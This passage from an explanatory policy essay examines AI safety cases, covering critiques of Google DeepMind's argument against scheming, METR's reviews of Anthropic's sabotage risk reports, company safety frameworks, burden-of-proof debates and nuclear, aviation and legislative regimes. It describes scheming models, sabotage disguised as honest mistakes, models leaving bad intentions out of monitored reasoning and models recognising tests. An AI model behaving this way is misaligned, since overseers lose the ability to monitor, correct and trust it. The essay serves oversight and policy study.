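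The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. The reviewers also understood that the company had worded its main claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. An accident is therefore a fair counterexample to that assumption.

The accidents are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming. They show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and do great damage before anyone reacts, and a saboteur with the same access could try to get such a change approved and pass it off as a mistake. But companies make huge numbers of changes, and few of the faulty ones cause a disaster. A saboteur would have to know which change would cause one and get that change approved. The Knight Capital example is weaker still because the losses were less than half the reviewers' own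 $1 billion threshold.

Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better example. In 2008 the French bank lost about €4.9 billion on positions that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had concealed with fictitious trades. He was trying to make money, not to damage the bank, but he deliberately deceived his overseers for months. Google DeepMind might reply that his stealth was at the top human level, but it never defined that level precisely, so no example can settle the point.

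### Limits of the review

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had supported the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, the company's public summary of the model, cites the safety case, but the company's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision. Some of the documents they found missing would not belong in a research paper, so those criticisms carry less weight if the safety case was only a research paper.

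Some of the reviewers had not worked on safety cases before. The reviewers followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice to try to show that a system is unsafe, which counters a developer's bias but risks the opposite one. Some of their objections concern departures from the notation that Bloomfield favours and have little bearing on whether the system is dangerous. They completed only one round of argument and don't report how Google DeepMind responded to the draft. The company had also limited its case to the model's immediate successors over four months, so by its own terms the case had lapsed before the review appeared.

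Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind (GDM) for publishing a clear argument, designing thoughtful tests, releasing them for others to use, and being unusually open about its doubts. They wrote that the gaps "reflect the current state of the field rather than a criticism unique to GDM". They argued only that the company had not justified its conclusion, and did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

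### Safety cases written after development

In one of their three counter-cases, the reviewers argued that no developer can justify releasing such a system by testing only the finished product. The developer must also show that it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering, and gives someone the authority to stop a release. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety case research as a whole. They think AI researchers use safety cases to justify a release after development has finished, whereas engineers use them to influence decisions from the first design until the system is retired. An AI developer working this way would ask, before training, whether a new design might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

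Safety engineers also found safety cases that departed from engineering practice by offering evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. One published template did this for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, and Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in Google DeepMind's case. The argument is needed to explain why failing an artificial task shows that a model would fail at a real attack.

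Alignment researchers have partly addressed this. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework later work builds on, deliberately covered only deployment decisions but said that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps that developers can take earlier. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both but consider the discussion insufficient. They particularly object to Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that arguments from an organisation's culture suit only less capable systems, because they think a more dangerous system needs a more careful organisation.

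Feakins and colleagues' own example covers two hazards: deceptive alignment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. If a developer cannot remove all weapons-related information from the training data, for instance, they suggest training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding further safeguards, and then deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The example shows how the parts of a safety case fit together, but its evidence comes from published research instead of a real product, so it does not show that a developer could complete such a case for a frontier model.

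Bloomfield and Rushby were harsher in 2024. They criticised company and government frameworks for lacking independent guards and layered defences, and for relying on weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, which they say "deliver very low confidence". They also thought the international commitments behind the frameworks concentrated on extreme scenarios involving malicious users and neglected small harms that become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

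The engineers' verdict on guards is now partly out of date. Anthropic, for example, has since cited monitoring of its coding agents as a safeguard, although in early 2026 the monitoring covered only about 10% of the agents' use. The engineers' criticism of testing still applies, as the Google DeepMind review shows, but Bloomfield worked on both the criticism and the review, so they are not independent.

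### Reviewers with more access

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which resemble safety cases. Anthropic says it published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in 2025 as practice for obligations it might later face under its safety policy. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe.

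For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted report, confidential test data and written answers to METR's questions. METR could also interview staff, but managed to interview only one before publishing. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Over successive drafts, METR's list of significant problems fell from six to three, and METR agreed that the risk was very low.

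METR also agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6, but with more reservations, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). METR was unsure whether Anthropic's tests would have exposed a model that was hiding misaligned goals. It also objected that the main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

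In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed partly because of its own later tests and partly because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field.

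METR's agreement with a developer's conclusion is compatible with the engineers' criticism. METR rates the quality of an argument separately from its own agreement with the conclusion, and it can use evidence that the developer never mentioned. Barrett and colleagues judged only whether the developer had justified its claim. An engineering regulator usually does the same, and sends a poor argument back even if the plant is probably safe.

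Access can also limit what reviewers publish. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could veto publication of the March review. METR reports that it reworded one minor point as a result and that none of its main conclusions depended on the change, but it wants to end such vetoes. Google has since become somewhat more open as well, by taking part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies.

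### What the companies promise

A safety framework sets out how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that the non-profit SaferAI had also used 65 criteria in an earlier assessment, where 0% meant that a framework did not mention a principle and 100% meant exemplary practice. Such scores measure published commitments, so a company might do more or less than its framework promises.

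By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or clear statements of who makes decisions. The institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows external release only after the company has judged a model's dangerous capabilities acceptable, but it describes its capability levels and safeguards for misalignment as illustrative.

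Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The commentator thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, may request an external review of the company's report but had not done so.

The same report disclosed a lapse of the kind engineers look for when they assess an organisation as well as its product. For eleven months, until April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations between contractors and Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Testing the models or the classifiers would not have revealed this, because the company had not switched the classifiers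 on for those conversations.

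## Should developers have to prove safety, or critics to show harm?

The public knows about those 133 million conversations because Anthropic disclosed them. If critics had to show that a model was dangerous before anyone could stop its release, they would often depend on the developer for evidence. Missing evidence would count against release if the developer had to show that the model was safe.

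This dispute involves both the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If critics must show that a disaster is more likely than not, they will fail, and the developer can release the model. If the developer must show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, it will fail and can't release the model. But if the developer only has to show that a disaster is less likely than not, it will succeed. Shifting the burden to developers therefore achieves little unless the standard is demanding.

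### Affirmative safety

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed both a burden and a standard. Regulators would name the risks that matter and set a threshold for each. A company developing or deploying high-risk AI would then have to show that its activities kept every risk below the threshold. They offered these thresholds as illustrations:

- 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, for cyberattacks that threaten national security, for other major national security threats, and for a widespread loss of control over AI, which could lead to human extinction;
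- 1 in 10,000 for a significant, widespread increase in discrimination, and for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions;
- 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation, and for an unprecedented concentration of power.

The proposal does not say whether these are chances per year, per model or per company, which makes a large difference. If companies released 100 models a year, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years would be about 3%. If 1 in 100,000 were the yearly limit for all AI together, the chance would be about 0.03%.

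Wasil and colleagues took their model from industries that already use numerical limits. They write that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the risk of death from reactor accidents to be below 0.1%, which a footnote explains is 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. For example, if a person's chance of dying in some other accident is 5 in 10,000 a year, a reactor may add no more than 5 in 10 million. But the Commission adopted this limit as a goal to guide its regulation, not as a condition for licensing each plant.

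They also cite a limit of once in 10,000 years for damage to a reactor's core. A hundred reactors at that limit would suffer core damage about once a century, though most such accidents need not kill anyone, because a containment building surrounds the core. On the scale they quote from IEC 61508, a failure with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 is "occasional", and only one below 1 in 10 million is "incredible". Their limit for losing control of AI, if it is a yearly figure, is at the edge of the "occasional" range.

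The proposed threshold would still be far below some developers' own estimates of the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI was about 10% to 25%. He was talking about AI as a whole, not one company's model, but even the lower figure is ten thousand times the threshold.

Developers could offer technical evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its development. Behavioural evidence includes ordinary testing and "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice helps train a model and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice. To show they understand a model's internals, developers might have to pick out the deceptive models from a group of 100 that give identical outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Developmental evidence would come from a design or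 training process with mathematical guarantees of safety. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case for safety, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier models.

Companies would also have to provide evidence about how they operate. This could include their security against model theft, an independent assessment of their safety culture like those at nuclear plants, and their emergency plans. An emergency plan might let a government halt a dangerous experiment or have a model withdrawn. By contrast, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST is voluntary and sets no level of acceptable risk.

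### The case for putting the duty on developers

Developers have much better access to the evidence than anyone else. They know how they trained a model, what their unpublished tests found and which safeguards were running. METR found the mistake in Anthropic's account of its training only because Anthropic answered its questions. A critic without that access could not have proved the mistake, even to a modest standard.

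Waiting for proof of harm also works badly when the harm is irreversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it cannot recall a pathogen or a model whose weights somebody has copied. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and 22 others, argues that frontier developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. In his essay *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024), Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, proposed that governments define red lines, such as a system copying itself without permission, and that developers show their systems will not cross them. He does not accept a developer's ignorance of how its model works as an excuse.

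The physicist Richard Feynman gave another reason when he investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets without causing an accident. Because the gas had eaten only a third of the way through a seal, NASA's managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion was a warning that they did not understand the seal. Wasil and colleagues quote his conclusion that escaping catastrophe once does not guarantee that the next flight will be safe unless engineers completely understand what happened.

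This argument applies directly to models that have behaved in ways their developers did not intend. It is weaker for models that have not behaved unexpectedly, although a short record without such behavior is little evidence of safety.

### Can anyone measure a risk of 1 in 100,000?

No accepted method can measure such a small risk for a frontier model. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that methods for assessing general-purpose AI were too new to support good quantitative analysis. Much narrower systems present the same difficulty. Adelard, a safety consultancy advising Britain's nuclear regulator, left the frequency of failure out of the risk tables in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) because that frequency may be hard to determine.

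Testing alone cannot prove that a model is safe. Even if tests established that a model failed on only 1 in 100,000 prompts, it would still fail 10,000 times a day when answering a billion prompts daily. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an assessor must also estimate how often a failure reaches someone able to exploit it, and how often every other safeguard then fails. If each of these three estimates could be ten times too low, multiplying them could give a result a thousand times too low.

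Defenders of the duty can reply that some safety arguments need no such estimate. A developer might show that a model lacks an ability required for the harm, as Google DeepMind tried to do for scheming. If the developer cannot show this, Russell thinks it should not release the model. His position is consistent, but a duty that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. Regulators who do not want a ban could set a standard that developers can meet with current methods and tighten it as methods improve.

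### Safety cases that reassure their authors

Making developers write safety cases may also produce bad safety cases. Nancy Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion and explain away the rest. She wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases had made systems safer.

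Her concern had a recent precedent. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He concluded that a proper safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. Those responsible had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for some thirty years, which was the same reasoning from past luck that Feynman had criticised. The safety case had therefore become paperwork to confirm that assumption.

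Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters and counter-cases are another remedy, because they require someone to argue against the safety case. If the law makes developers prove safety, it should also make them pay for independent reviewers who try to refute the proof.

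### Would companies do it in time?

In *AI Companies Are Unlikely to Make High-Assurance Safety Cases If Timelines Are Short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, developers would probably be unable to show with high confidence that it was safe, and probably would not stop either. Anthropic's retreat from its promise of delay fits his prediction.

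His argument is mainly about what companies will do under competitive pressure. A law binding all of them would reduce that pressure, so his forecast can be a reason to legislate. But no law can supply the missing science, and a national law does not bind foreign competitors.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring proof of safety before use also delays benefits, and rules written early may be wrong. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, pointed out that there were no case studies of the worst AI incidents and no statistics from which to estimate their frequency. He thought AI risk management could take decades to become as mature as that of older industries. He therefore rejected both delaying AI until risk management matured and leaving AI unregulated until then. He preferred companies to adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them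 often. Governments could require general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Frequent revision works well for software because most mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. It works less well for catastrophic risks, where the most informative failures are too harmful to risk. Companies can also weaken a commitment when they revise it, as Anthropic did. Still, Karnofsky's criticism of fixed rules is a good one. If a regulator had written detailed requirements for behavioural tests in 2024, companies might now be passing those tests with models that can detect when they are being tested.

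Britain's nuclear industry shows that delay can do harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to review the industry's regulation, listed "insufficient understanding of the cost of delays" among the themes of its interim report. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations in the taskforce's final report. A late reactor can mean years of extra pollution from the fuels it would have replaced, so an authority that counts only the reactor's own risks will be too cautious. An AI regulator would also be too cautious if it ignored the lives a medical system might save.

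### Reactors and aircraft with AI in them

British nuclear operators already have to prove safety, so the way their regulator treats AI gives some idea of how the duty might work. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), concludes that an AI component cannot at present be as reliable as conventional software. The usual justification relies on "production excellence" and independent assessment, and both are harder to establish for AI. Good practice in AI development changes too fast for "production excellence" to have a settled meaning, and independent assessors can often do little with a trained model except test it from the outside. Bloomfield was lead author of Adelard's earlier study for ONR, so these conclusions are not wholly independent of his other criticisms.

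Adelard saw a possible case for using AI in nuclear plants. An operator must reduce the plant's risk as low as reasonably practicable, and even a somewhat unreliable AI component might reduce it overall, for example by letting a robot enter a contaminated building instead of a person. The benefits therefore count in the safety argument, which partly answers the objection about delay. Adelard advised starting with uses that barely affect safety, such as predicting when parts need maintenance, and leaving fully autonomous systems until later. It judged that the industry was still early in the first of three phases, and that the last could take up to ten years.

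*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports a seven-month project in which ONR, operators and other regulators tried out the duty on two proposed uses of AI. The participants held workshops and drafted mock assurance cases, but did not put any AI into service. In the first use, AI would examine X-ray images of welds and flag those with unacceptable defects. A radiographer would review every flagged image, but only a sample of those the AI cleared. In the second, AI would estimate how runny radioactive sludge was from video of it dropping, and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container.

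The target for the welds was to find at least 90% of unacceptable defects, with 95% confidence, which is the industry's existing standard. A system that found 29 defects in a row would meet it, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That is far fewer than the 300,000 trials needed for a rate of 1 in 100,000, but the 29 defects would have to be representative, and good welders produce few defects to test on. The developers had trained and tested their models without images of normal welds, so those tests could not show how often the system would raise a false alarm.

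ONR found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said in its announcement that this was not a formal regulatory position. An operator that buys AI remains legally accountable for it, even if the supplier's intellectual property makes the evidence hard to get.

According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants in an international trial found similar limits. They concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that plants still need layered defences.

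Aviation regulators also put the duty on the developer. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires developers to demonstrate that AI is safe before it is used, but concedes that the industry lacks a method for this. The FAA expects existing regulations, with new assurance methods, to be adequate for "learned" AI, which is fixed before it flies. It treats "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, as a research topic. It also wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses before allowing more critical ones.

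In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told other aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It wants the amount of evidence required to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system, so a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. EASA's detailed specifications are still proposals.

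In both industries, the duty has not kept AI out, but AI is starting with limited, lower-risk uses. A frontier developer asking for the same treatment would have to accept similar limits or find a kind of evidence that these regulators do not yet have.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to demanding proof. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define what risk they will accept, decide before release whether the model's risk is acceptable by that definition, and justify the decision in a report to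 the EU's AI Office.

The burden is therefore on the developer, but the developer also chooses the standard. The code sets no figure like 1 in 100,000, and a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before release. This duty to justify requires more than disclosure but less than the proof that a nuclear operator must provide.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not merely because the risk is too high. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed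 it in 2024.

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in its RAISE Act in 2025. The prohibition would not have made developers prove safety in advance, because the state would have had to show in court that a risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require disclosure, including reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.
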